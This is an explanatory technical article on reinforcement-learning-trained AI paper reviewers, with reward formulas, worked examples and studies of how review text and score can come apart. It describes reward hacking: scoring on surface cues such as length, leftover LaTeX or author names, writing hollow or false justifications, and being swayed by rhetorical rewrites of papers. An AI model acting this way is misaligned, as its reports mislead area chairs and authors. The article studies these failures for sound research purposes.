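# Do AI Reviewers Rewarded for Matching Human Ratings Write Reviews That Justify Their Scores?

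## Background: AI reviewers, human ratings, and three ways text and score can come apart

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a scientific paper and writes a review with a numerical score. Since 2025, several research groups have trained such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a number (the reward) for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned a high reward. One common reward measures how close the model's score is to the score that human reviewers gave the same paper. A rating reward depends only on this closeness and not on the written review, so a model could learn to predict the human score well while its text stops explaining the score it gives.

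Decoupling refers to this weak link between text and score. The term has three senses, and each needs its own test. There is little direct evidence because few groups have trained a reviewer on a rating reward alone. Much of what researchers know comes from AI reviewers trained in other ways, or from models that grade work in other fields.

### The review form and the rating scale

Most of this work uses data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences. The retrospective on the 2026 round (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 submissions, of which 27.4% were accepted, and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. The ICLR (2026) fact sheet lists 11,603 submissions for the year before. Such rapid growth is the usual argument for automating part of the review process.

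Each paper goes to three to five reviewers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes the review form. A reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and writes questions for the authors. The reviewer also scores soundness, presentation and contribution, states a level of confidence, and gives an overall rating. AI reviewers learn to match the overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 it had six possible values, which *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) lists with their wording: 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold), 6 (marginally above it), 8 (accept) and 10 (strong accept). For 2026 the conference switched to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so a 5 from 2025 has no exact counterpart in 2026.

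A review's text is supposed to justify its rating. In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR asks reviewers to recommend acceptance or rejection "with one or two key reasons" and then give supporting arguments. It also asks them to mark additional advice as help for the authors and not necessarily part of the decision. One of the guide's sample reviews opens with four numbered reasons for rejection and closes with a list of suggested improvements that did not affect the score.

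Area chairs, the senior researchers who turn reviews into decisions, need those reasons. During the 2026 round, someone leaked reviewers' identities, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs. The new chairs had to work out from the written discussion where each paper would have ended up, which they could not have done from scores alone.

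### Public records and noisy scores

ICLR became the standard training source because it publishes reviews, author replies and decisions online under a licence that permits reuse, and keeps them there even for rejected papers. It is keeping this rule for its 2027 round. Many other venues publish reviews only for accepted papers, or not at all, and a model trained only on accepted papers would have little chance to learn what a rejection looks like.

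The scores are noisy. Kargaran and colleagues found that two reviewers of the same 2025 paper differed by an average of about 1.5 points, or 0.162 of the nine-point range. The gap was still 1.3 points after the authors had replied and the reviewers had seen one another's scores. In papers with four reviews, the lowest score was most often a 3 and the highest most often a 6, so a typical paper had one reviewer who favoured rejection and another who leaned towards acceptance.

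Averaging a paper's ratings smooths this out, but the averages are close together. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, which also cover earlier years, the average rating of a 2025 submission was 5.12, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Accepted papers averaged 6.43 and rejected ones 4.77. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined 27,142 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 and found 10,416 of them within half a standard deviation of the point where acceptance is as likely as rejection.

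Small changes in a rating can therefore change a paper's outcome. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, modelled the 2026 decisions as a cut-off on average rating. In that model, about 30% of the decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer of a paper had changed their rating by one step on the scale.

A rating reward compares the model's score with the average of a few disagreeing opinions. That average is usually near the middle of the scale, so a model that always gives a middling score is seldom far off.

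### From predicting scores to rewarding them

The first systems predicted scores and acceptance decisions without writing reviews. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, released the first public collection of peer reviews for research, with 14,700 paper drafts and 10,700 expert reviews. They used it to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and which scores a reviewer gave for qualities such as originality. Simple classifiers using features of the paper made 6% to 21% fewer errors on acceptance than a program that always guessed rejection.

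Language models made it possible to generate the review as well. The standard method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on many papers and their reviews until it assigns high probability to similar reviews. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CycleReviewer, fine-tuned on 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The model simulates several reviewers in turn, writing strengths and weaknesses and then scores for each, and averages their overall ratings. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepReviewer, fine-tuned on 13,378 papers. Its training examples included intermediate reasoning, written largely by other language models, about novelty, the points human reviewers had raised, and the evidence for each point. Another model checked every example and removed those whose reasoning contradicted the final evaluation.

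Researchers judge the scores of such systems with two main measures. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in either direction, between the model's score and the human average. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) measures how closely the model's ranking of the papers matches the human ranking. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for an identical order.

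Average error and rank correlation can give very different results. Suppose four papers have average human ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 7. A program that always answers 5.5 has an average error of 1.0, but it can't rank the papers because it gives them all the same score. A program that answers 6, 7, 8 and 9 puts them in the right order, for a rank correlation of 1, even though its average error is 2.0.

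On 634 papers from ICLR 2025, DeepReviewer had a mean absolute error of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.40, compared with 1.21 and 0.27 for the larger version of CycleReviewer. If average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25, based on Paper Copilot's figures, a program that gives every paper the overall mean would have an error of about 1.0, which is lower than CycleReviewer's and close to DeepReviewer's. The comparison is rough, since ratings of the test papers may be more or less spread out than those of the whole field, but it suggests treating low error with suspicion unless the rank correlation is also decent. The same caution applies to the headline result of Weng and colleagues, an error 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers. A single reviewer's score is a noisy estimate of the average, so a program can achieve a lower error by keeping its scores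 near the middle.

Zhu and colleagues graded the text separately, using an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge read two reviews of a paper and picked the better one. DeepReviewer therefore received one set of marks for its scores and another for its prose, and good marks on both would not show that the prose explains the scores.

Later AI reviewers were trained with reinforcement learning. In May 2025 Pawin Taechoyotin and Daniel Acuna presented REMOR, which they trained on several rewards at once (cited in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, 2026, another such project). In August 2025 *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward for matching the average human rating with one from an LLM judge that read the text. The team also removed some of the papers with average ratings between 5 and 6 from the training data, to keep the model from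 settling on middle scores.

Zeng and colleagues explain why the score became a reward by calling reviewing a "non-verifiable problem with a partially verifiable outcome". Reinforcement learning had recently done well in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. The rating is the only part of a review that allows a similar check. A program can subtract the model's rating from the human average for millions of outputs with very little computation.

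Review text has no single correct answer. Two competent reviewers can find different faults in a paper and both be right, so counting the words a machine review shares with a human one measures little of value. An LLM judge can grade the text, but each grade takes another run of a large model, and the judge also makes errors. The rating is only "partially" verifiable, because the paper's true score is unknown and the human average is a summary of opinions.

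Later systems put more weight on the text. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes two training phases. The first uses only rewards that a fixed rule can compute, for valid steps, a complete review, and a score close to the human one. The second adds an LLM judge of the text, at twice the weight of the score. *ActReview* (2026) starts from SFT and then rewards the text against a rubric of weighted criteria. Rewarding the text is good practice, but combining it with the rating reward makes the rating reward's own effect hard to isolate, which is partly why clean evidence on it is scarce.

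### Three senses of decoupling

An invented example shows how a review's text and score can fail to match. A paper on rainfall forecasting reports removing half the connections in a neural network with no loss of accuracy. It tests the method on two datasets, runs each experiment once, and compares the method with a single older one. Three human reviewers gave the paper 6, 6 and 8, an average of 6.7. Three AI reviewers then read it, and each gives a stated score (the number the AI reviewer outputs) of 7. All three miss the human average by 0.3, so they receive the same reward for matching human ratings.

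The first AI reviewer is harsh:

> Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, so the claim of no loss is unsupported. The only competing method tested is out of date. The main result could be noise. Score: 7.

This is disagreement, because the text reads like a 4 but the score is a 7. To measure the gap, an experimenter removes the stated score and has a separate reader, human or machine, assign a number from the text alone. This number, called the text-derived score, is three points below the stated score here.

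Another AI reviewer is balanced:

> Halving the network helps forecasters who lack large computers, and the result holds on both datasets. Some doubt remains because the evidence comes from single runs and a comparison with one old competing method. The method is simple and the paper explains it well. Score: 7.

Nothing looks wrong with this review, but its text may have no effect on its score. Suppose an experimenter stops the model just before it writes the score, swaps in the harsh text above, and lets it continue. If the model still writes 7, and would do so after any other text, this is causal independence. The 7 must then come from something else, perhaps a surface feature, which is a property such as length or formatting that correlates with high ratings and that a model can detect without judging the work. Reading the review can't reveal causal independence, so the experimenter has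 to change the text and check whether the score changes.

The last AI reviewer is hollow:

> The paper is well written and the method is novel. Repeated runs on five datasets support the claim. A longer discussion of related work would help. Score: 7.

The text matches the score, but the reasons it gives do not justify the score. The first and last sentences could apply to thousands of papers, and the middle sentence is false, because the authors used only two datasets and did not repeat any experiments. This is a case of missing grounds, and only someone who compares the review with the paper will notice it.

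A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. With some further invented results, each of the three fails exactly one:

| AI reviewer | Do text and score agree? | Does the text influence the score? | Are the reasons true and specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | No: the text reads like a 4 | Yes: after a milder text the model writes 8 | Yes |
| Balanced | Yes | No: the model writes 7 after any text | Yes |
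| Hollow | Yes | Yes: after the harsh text the model writes 4 | No: generic or false |

The balanced reviewer shows why agreement between a review's text and its score is weak evidence that the text influenced the score. The two can match because each depends separately on the paper's quality. A model can also fix the score early and write a review to fit it, in which case the text will match the score closely without having affected it.

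A review can also be unreliable even when its text influences its score. The hollow reviewer bases its score on its text, but the text is made up. An area chair would probably be better off with the harsh reviewer, even though its text and score contradict each other, because the text at least names the paper's real faults.

A system's design can make the written review more likely to influence the score, but it doesn't guarantee that influence. In *RubricReviewer*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer whose final stage receives only the written judgements and the paper's abstract. That stage has to get most of its information about the paper from the judgements, though it could still guess a score from the abstract.

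Human reviews are also an imperfect standard. Kang and colleagues tried to recover reviewers' scores for individual qualities from the text of nine reviews. They could infer only about half of the scores, because the text did not discuss the other qualities. The scores they did infer were off by an average of 0.51 on a five-point scale. Kitch and Shah found that some ICLR reviewers gave overall ratings well above or below what their own scores for soundness, presentation and contribution would normally imply. In their simplified model of the 2026 round, removing that discrepancy would have changed nearly 16% of decisions. An AI reviewer that learned from such reviews may have picked up some of these inconsistencies before it was rewarded for matching ratings, so a fair test of the reward needs to compare the same model's reviews from before and after reinforcement learning.

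## How a rating reward is computed and which parts of a review it trains

A rating reward reduces a whole review to one number. Following one system from input to update can show which parts of the review that number trains. ReviewRL, Zeng and colleagues' AI reviewer, is a good example because its rating reward is a short formula.

### From paper to reward in ReviewRL

ReviewRL gathers background before reviewing a paper. A small language model reads the paper and writes three questions about its novelty, its methods and its relation to earlier work. A search tool looks for answers on the preprint server arXiv and returns related papers with excerpts. The reviewer model receives the paper and this material. It then writes a block of reasoning, a review with strengths and weaknesses, and a rating, all as one stream of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model produces one at a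 time).

Researchers call one such complete output a rollout. During reinforcement learning, ReviewRL produces eight rollouts per paper. A program takes the rating from each rollout and compares it with the average human rating. The roughly 18,000 training papers came from several conferences, so Zeng and colleagues first converted all human ratings to a scale from 1 to 10. The comparison uses a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function:

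rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the human average, ŝ is the model's score, and σ sets how fast the reward falls as the error grows. An exact match gets a reward of 1. If we assume σ = 1, the reward is 0.61 for a score one point off, 0.14 for two points off, and 0.01 for three points off. A much smaller σ would give nearly all early rollouts a reward close to zero, and a much larger one would reward a rough guess almost as much as an exact match.

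The system also subtracts a point for each required part that is missing, such as the reasoning block. The two terms combine as follows:

rule-based reward = clip(α × rating reward + β × format penalty, 0, 1)

The weights α and β balance the terms, and "clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If both weights are 1, a rollout with a perfect rating but no reasoning block gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a second missing part doesn't lower the reward further. A complete review whose rating is three points off gets 0.01, barely more than a malformed one.

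The format penalty only checks that each part of the review is present, so any text in those parts satisfies it. Zeng and colleagues added an LLM judge because the rating reward alone had led to generic reviews.

### Linear rewards

*ProReviewer* describes an agent that reads a paper section by section, usually in about 20 steps, and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. Its score reward falls in a straight line:

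score reward = max(0, 1 − |ŝ − s| / κ)

With κ = 9, the width of a scale from 1 to 10, each point of error lowers the reward by about 0.11. A score three points off still earns 0.67, compared with 0.01 under the Gaussian.

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a linear penalty. It fine-tunes a model on reviews of about 20,000 papers, then applies reinforcement learning in which the only part of a review that affects the reward is its rating, extracted by a pattern-matching program. The target is the paper's later citation count, divided by five and capped at 10, rather than a human rating. The reward starts at 10 and loses 1.8 for each point of error. A rating of at least 7 earns a bonus of 4 if the paper later received more than 150 citations.

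The reward does not depend on the review's rationale for its rating, which Rasool and colleagues suggest editors can inspect by reading the full review. If the review discussed a different paper, the reward would be the same as long as the program could find the same rating.

### How credit reaches the text

Reinforcement learning turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than a baseline. ProReviewer and ReviewGuard both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of all rollouts for the same paper from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that GRPO typically gives every token in an output the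 same advantage, so the opening words of the reasoning get the same credit as the final score.

Suppose human reviewers gave a paper an average score of 5.4, and a model produces four rollouts with scores of 5, 5, 6 and 8. One of the 5s comes with a specific review, which points out that the main experiment lacks an obvious comparison. The other comes with a generic review that would fit almost any paper. The figures below are illustrative and assume that only the score is rewarded.

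| Rollout | Score | Gaussian reward (σ = 1) | Advantage | Linear reward (κ = 9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific review | 5 | 0.92 | +0.65 | 0.96 | +0.65 |
| Generic review | 5 | 0.92 | +0.65 | 0.96 | +0.65 |
| Review scored 6 | 6 | 0.84 | +0.42 | 0.93 | +0.43 |
| Review scored 8 | 8 | 0.03 | −1.72 | 0.71 | −1.73 |

The specific and generic reviews have the same advantage, so training reinforces both equally. If the review scored 8 contained the most careful criticism of the four, training would make that criticism less likely.

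The two formulas also produce nearly identical advantages here. The linear rewards are much closer together, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale. The choice of formula matters more when a system adds other rewards before dividing, as ProReviewer does, because the score then has less influence on the total under the flatter linear formula. It also matters for scores far off the mark. On this paper, the Gaussian formula gives a 9 and a 10 practically the same reward, while the linear formula gives the 9 a higher reward.

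ReviewRL uses a different algorithm, *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its basic version compares each rollout with the average over a large batch of rollouts for many papers. Two 5s for the same paper still earn the same reward, but a rollout can also earn an above-average reward because its paper's rating was easy to guess. Suppose the model gives a 6 in all eight rollouts for each of two papers. If the human average is 5.5 for one and 2.5 for the other, the rewards are 0.88 and 0.002. Training then makes all eight reviews of the typical paper more likely, including any hollow ones, and all eight reviews of the unusual paper less likely. These effects cancel out over many samples, but ReviewRL's training took only 15 optimisation steps, so some of this noise may have remained.

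One part of the signal in REINFORCE++ does differ from token to token. The algorithm subtracts a penalty when the model's word choices drift from those of the SFT model it started from. This keeps the writing close to the SFT model's, whether that was good or bad.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can also vary the credit within a text. It trains a second network to estimate, at each point in the output, how much reward will follow. That network learns from the same final reward, so it receives no separate information about whether a criticism is true. Zeng and colleagues tried all three algorithms with their combined reward and found little difference between them, at least for the scores. The mean squared error of the ratings fell from 2.83 before reinforcement learning to 2.59 with REINFORCE++, 2.63 with GRPO and 2.69 with PPO.

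ProReviewer gives the final score reward to every step of a rollout (one whole investigation), including steps in which the agent only opened a section or wrote a note. A step that finds a real error therefore gets the same credit from the score as a step that misreads a table in the same rollout.

### When the text can earn credit

The tie between the two 5s concerns a single group of rollouts. Over many groups, text can still earn credit if it changes the score that follows. The probability of a rollout is the probability of its text given the paper, multiplied by the probability of its score given the paper and the text. The training update therefore splits into two terms:

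update = advantage × (gradient of log P(text | paper) + gradient of log P(score | paper, text))

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make that text or score more likely. Averaged over many rollouts, the text term makes texts that tend to precede accurate scores more likely. If the score does not depend on the text, every text has the same average reward and the text term averages to zero. Training then changes the text only through random variation and through side effects of training the score, since the same weights produce both the text and the score.

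Suppose that, for the same paper with a human average of 5.4, the model writes a 5 in 90% of cases and an 8 in 10% after the specific review, but a 5 in only 60% and an 8 in 40% after the generic review. The average Gaussian rewards are then 0.83 and 0.57, so training does favour the specific review.

A rating reward favours text that helps the model predict the rating, whether or not that text is a good reason for the rating. If remarking on a paper's polish led to more accurate scores than pointing out a flaw in its proof, training would favour the remark about polish.

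In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. The reward was one minus the absolute error, the same kind of linear reward that ProReviewer uses. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving its prediction, so the reward for an accurate prediction also trained the reasoning.

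The team then swapped the reasoning between the original model and the trained one. The original model's mean squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.021 when it continued from the trained model's reasoning. The trained model's error rose from 0.015 to 0.070 when it continued from the original model's reasoning. So most of the improvement came through the reasoning text.

There are reasons to doubt that this training works as well for reviewing. Calculating the average payoff of each option helps predict choices between gambles, but there is no comparable calculation for a paper's rating. Even for gambles, the reasoning text wasn't necessary for accuracy, since SFT versions that gave only the prediction had about the same error as the version that reasoned. Reinforcement learning can also only reward helpful reasoning if the model sometimes produces it. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues repeated the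 training with a smaller model, its reasoning did not calculate and compare the payoffs, and its error was 0.053, compared with 0.016 with SFT.

In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a finer training signal for the text written by LLM judges that grade chatbot answers. They point out that standard methods give identical advantages to all outputs that end in the same score. Their method calculates the model's expected score from the probability it assigns to each possible digit. If the correct score is 5, a text that leads to an expected score of 4.99 gets a higher reward than one that leads to 4.70, even if the model would print a 5 in both cases.

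In one of Zhang and colleagues' models, the average correlation with reference scores was 0.632 after SFT. Standard reinforcement learning raised it to 0.641 with a reward for exact matches and to 0.634 with a reward based on squared error, while REAL raised it to 0.679. REAL also corrects the final score directly during training, but a version without that correction still reached 0.673, so rewarding the reasoning produced nearly all of the gain. The reasoning became more useful for predicting scores, but these results don't show whether a human reader would find it more accurate.

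### What guessing earns

A model can earn a good part of a rating reward without assessing the paper. Suppose human averages follow a bell curve centred on the model's guess, with standard deviation τ. The expected Gaussian reward is then

σ / √(σ² + τ²)

Suppose σ = 1 and τ = 1.2, which is close to the spread of average ratings at ICLR 2025. A model that always guesses the mean earns an expected reward of about 0.64. If it finds a cue that explains 30% of the variance in ratings, the remaining variance is about 1.01 and the expected reward rises to about 0.71. The reward would be the same whether the cue was the quality of the experiments or the number of figures.

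Guessing does even better under ProReviewer's linear formula. With the same spread, a constant guess has an average error of about 0.96 points and receives a reward of about 0.89. The cue raises this to 0.91. *ProReviewer* also uses the formula to evaluate finished systems on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026. Its two trained models score 0.88 and 0.89, its reimplementation of ReviewRL scores 0.89, and reviewers trained only by SFT score 0.84 or 0.85. If the test papers' ratings had a spread of about 1.2, giving every paper the mean rating would match the best of these scores. The spread may have been different on that year's new scale, but a high score on this measure is as suspect as a low average error.

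Some cues let a model do much better than a constant guess without writing a review. *PaperScorer* (2026) introduces models that predict acceptance or rejection directly from the paper. The versions that use images of the pages beat DeepReview baselines, which do write reviews, at predicting decisions and ranking papers. When Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, was given the predicted chance of acceptance while acting as a reviewer, its accuracy at predicting decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. None of these systems was trained with a rating reward, but the results show that a model can improve its verdict without finding better reasons.

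### Rating collapse and data balancing

When Zeng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model without prior supervised fine-tuning, its ratings collapsed to around 6 and barely distinguished one paper from another.

The reward formula may explain why the model settled on a 6. Language models without special training tend to overrate papers, and many of the human averages in the training data lie between 5 and 6. Suppose the averages centre on 5.5, again with σ = 1 and τ = 1.2. A model that always answers 8 earns about 0.18, while one that always answers 5 or always answers 6 earns about 0.61. A model that starts too high therefore gains a lot by lowering its rating to 6, but nothing more by lowering it to 5. This is only a plausible explanation, since the actual σ may be different.

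A collapse is also hard to reverse. If all rollouts for a paper give a 6, every reward equals GRPO's baseline, so all the advantages are zero. With a batch-wide baseline, a 6 for a very weak paper still has a negative advantage, but no rollout gives a lower score that training could reinforce.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues produced an extreme version of this in their work on gambles by replacing the real choices with random numbers, so that nothing the model wrote could improve its predictions. The model ended up predicting 50% every time, which is the best constant answer and earns an average of 0.75 out of 1 if the random numbers are spread evenly. Its reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was very small in that experiment, so little kept its wording close to the starting model's once the reasoning had stopped being useful.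 Real ratings are partly predictable, so a rating reward need not have such a drastic effect on reviews.

Zeng and colleagues used two remedies. They first fine-tuned the model on reviews with long reasoning from ICLR 2024, which taught it the format and brought its ratings closer to human ones. They also rebalanced the reinforcement learning data by giving more weight to papers with very high or very low ratings and removing some with middling ratings. Rebalancing lowers the reward for a constant guess. For example, if it raised the spread of ratings from 1.2 to 2, the reward for guessing the mean would fall from 0.64 to 0.45.

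Rebalancing alone helped only partly, but when it was combined with SFT, the model used the whole range of ratings. On 472 test papers sampled evenly across the rating scale, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34 after SFT and 0.63 after reinforcement learning, so the model had become better at telling papers apart. However, this result comes from the combined reward, and the correlation can't show whether the model was judging the work or had found better cues. Rebalancing doesn't remove the incentive to use such cues. In the illustration with a spread of 2, a cue that explains 30% of the variance would raise the reward from 0.45 to 0.51.

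Ratings can also bunch together without collapsing completely. Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on 1,000 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. For the most-cited tenth, the target was above 9 and the model's average rating was 6.48. For the least-cited tenth, the target was about 1.2 and the average rating was 5.37. The ratings fell within a narrow band but still ordered the papers well, with a rank correlation with citations of 0.78. Reinforcement learning had raised the average rating of the least-cited tenth from 4.98, already far too high, to 5.37, so part of what the model learned was to give higher ratings.

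### Why the score comes after the text

Each token a language model generates can depend only on the tokens before it. If the score came first, the review could not influence it and could only justify a score that was already set. ReviewRL therefore places the rating after the reasoning and the review. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also added a small bonus to the reward whenever the prediction came after the reasoning.

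Because the model writes the review text before the rating, the text can influence the rating. But the paper is still in the model's context at that point, so the model can base the rating on the paper, or on a cue in the paper, without using its review.

The model can also choose its rating in the reasoning block, before it writes the review. If the reasoning concludes that the paper is borderline and deserves a 5, the model can base both a lukewarm review and a rating of 5 on that conclusion. The review and the rating will agree, but the rating may depend only on the reasoning and not on the review that authors and area chairs read.

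In ProReviewer, the agent builds its review as an outline and can enter the overall score at any step. It is instructed to add entries to the outline only when it is confident in the evidence. Every strength and weakness must cite entries in the log, but the score needs no citation. An agent could enter a 5 after reading the introduction, go through the remaining sections, and earn the same score reward as one that weighed all its notes before entering a 5.

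Training can even weaken an existing link between a review's text and its score. Suppose a model receives an average reward of 0.57 when it bases its score on its review, and 0.71 when it relies on a cue in the paper. The score term in the update will then favour relying on the cue, and the review will gradually lose its influence on the score, even though the model still writes it first.

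## What the predicted score responds to: surface features and planted errors

A rating reward reinforces the use of any cue that helps predict the human score, so an accurate score doesn't show which cues the reviewer used. Researchers can test for this by editing papers. A reviewer that judges the work should give roughly the same score when only the presentation changes. If researchers instead plant an error in the science without changing the presentation, the review should identify the error, and the score should drop if the error is serious.

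Most of the AI reviewers in these tests were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or only prompted. The closest to a reviewer rewarded only for matching human ratings is a reimplementation of ReviewRL, which was also rewarded for its review text.

### Predicting decisions from surface features

The PeerRead classifiers of 2018 were an early sign of how much a program can predict without judging a paper. Kang and colleagues gave them features such as the number of theorems and equations and whether the paper had an appendix, which was one of the most useful features for ICLR papers. These features don't depend on whether the theorems are correct or the experiments are sound.

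In October 2026, *PaperScorer* repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with about 25,000 ICLR submissions. Half had been accepted and half rejected, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was right 61.1% of the time. Its features included length, references, mathematical notation and counts of certain words.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.47. With the other features held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in (log) length multiplied the odds of acceptance by e^0.47, or about 1.6. The number of sentences in the abstract came next (0.23), followed by variety of vocabulary (0.21) and references to figures per page (0.18). Long sentences and rare words were associated with rejection. Confident words such as "clearly" and "superior" had a weight of only 0.03. Length would therefore be much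 more useful than confident wording to a model trained to match human verdicts, at least when confident wording is measured by a simple word count.

Fine-tuned language models did somewhat better than the simple features. The version that read the papers' text reached 66.0%, and the version that saw images of the pages reached 68.3%. The larger DeepReview model, which writes a review before deciding, reached 64.9%. The simple features achieved about 60% of the best model's improvement over chance. No predictor could be right every time, because committees disagree. *PaperScorer* roughly estimates that the ceiling for this kind of test is near 80%, based on an experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

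Some of the remaining improvement may come from how the pages look. When the researchers shrank each paper's pages into a single image, the share of text the underlying model could read fell from about 80% to about 30%, but accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%. The text that was still legible may explain part of that accuracy, so the experiment doesn't prove that appearance alone is enough to reach it.

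The image model's predicted chance of acceptance also had a rank correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.38 for the larger DeepReview model. The image model writes no review, so even a good rank correlation is weak evidence that a reviewer's criticisms produced its scores.

### Reinforcement learning on the decision

*PaperScorer* also includes an experiment with a reward similar to a rating reward. The model reasoned in writing and then chose "accept" or "reject". A correct choice earned 0.8, and following the required format earned 0.2. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

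Rewarding the verdict does not always teach a model to exploit surface features, since this model did not learn to. Before training, it accepted about 99% of papers. After training, the text version still accepted 93% and was right 56.1% of the time, while the image version accepted 73% and was right 55.0% of the time. Both had a rank correlation with human ratings of only 0.03. The logistic regression on word counts did better than either version.

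The starting point probably explains much of this failure, because a model that nearly always accepts gives GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. A rating collapse causes the same problem. A model may have access to a surface feature without using it to score papers, so the feature's influence has to be measured.

### Acceptance decisions leaked by formatting

Some datasets contain cues unrelated to the science or the writing. *PaperScorer* reports an audit of public collections used to train or test AI reviewers. One of its signals, labelled "source", means that the paper's text still contains commands from LaTeX, the typesetting language most machine learning researchers write in, such as the command that opens an equation. The signal is unrelated to whether the authors released their code.

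In the 2024 part of DeepReview's data, 78.7% of accepted papers contained leftover commands, compared with 41.2% of rejected papers. This is probably because the collection mixes papers from different sources, some converted from LaTeX files and others from PDFs. On an equal mix of accepted and rejected papers, a program that accepted every paper with leftover commands and rejected the rest would be right about 69% of the time. The best PaperScorer model did equally well on cleaned ICLR papers, though the two sets of papers differ. In the 2025 part, the figures were 53.0% and 37.8%, and the same rule would be right about 58% of the time.

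The leak can also help a model predict ratings. According to Paper Copilot, 2,260 papers accepted at ICLR 2024 had an average rating of 6.44, and 3,438 rejected papers averaged 4.73. If DeepReview's collection had the same mix, papers with leftover commands would average about 5.7 and papers without them about 5.1. A model could reduce its error by adding roughly 0.6 points whenever it saw a leftover command, and no reader of its review would guess that this was the reason for the higher score.

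ReviewRL's SFT stage also used reviews from ICLR 2024, but the audit did not cover its training files, so we don't know whether ReviewRL learned from this kind of leak. The risk is especially high for that year because the conference website has only the final versions of accepted papers, which name their authors, while rejected papers remain anonymous. In the raw files that the audit examined, author names appeared in 99.7% of accepted papers and 0.4% of rejected ones. If a team downloaded the papers after the decisions and didn't remove the names, its model could have used them to tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

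### Why correlations are not enough

Longer papers get better ratings, but they may also contain more experiments. Even after cleaning, it is hard to tell whether a score that rises with length is responding to the length itself or to the additional experiments.

Shin and Sala's *VoirDire* (2026) makes this problem precise for panels of LLM judges. In a simplified version of its model, the scores that several judges give an item are

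x = uq + vc

Here q is the item's quality, c is a surface property such as length, and u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to q and c. If q and c are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution, and u and v are at right angles and of equal length, many different choices of u and v produce exactly the same pattern of scores. More data of the same kind can't show which choice is right, so the judges may agree because they all recognise quality or because they all like long answers.

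When two versions differ only in c, subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels the quality term and shows how the judges respond to the surface. Shin and Sala used such pairs to correct the combined scores of 11 small language models. On Review-5K, a dataset of paper reviews, the corrected scores had a mean absolute error of 1.86, compared with 2.48 for a plain average of the judges and 1.96 for the best earlier method of combining them. These were general models acting as judges, but a trained reviewer can be tested in the same way, by editing a paper and checking whether the score changes.

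### Changing the rhetoric

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) applied this method to 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper along six dimensions of writing, with a "positive" and a "negative" version for each dimension. For example, a positive version might state the paper's novelty more assertively, and the negative version more cautiously.

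Five general-purpose models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites: GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each used both a standard prompt and a strict one. None was a dedicated reviewer trained to match ratings.

Rewriting in two directions helps separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of rewriting itself. If a model gives higher scores to any prose that another model has polished, both versions should gain. The table gives the average change in overall score from the original paper, across all reviewers, rewriters and prompts.

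| What changed | Positive version | Negative version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
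| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

How a paper framed its claims and evidence affected its predicted score much more than how elaborate its sentences were. The framing of the evidence changed the probability of at least a weak acceptance by 13 percentage points on average. Effects varied widely between combinations of models. The largest rise from emphasising evidence was 0.93 points, and the largest fall from cautious claims was 0.73.

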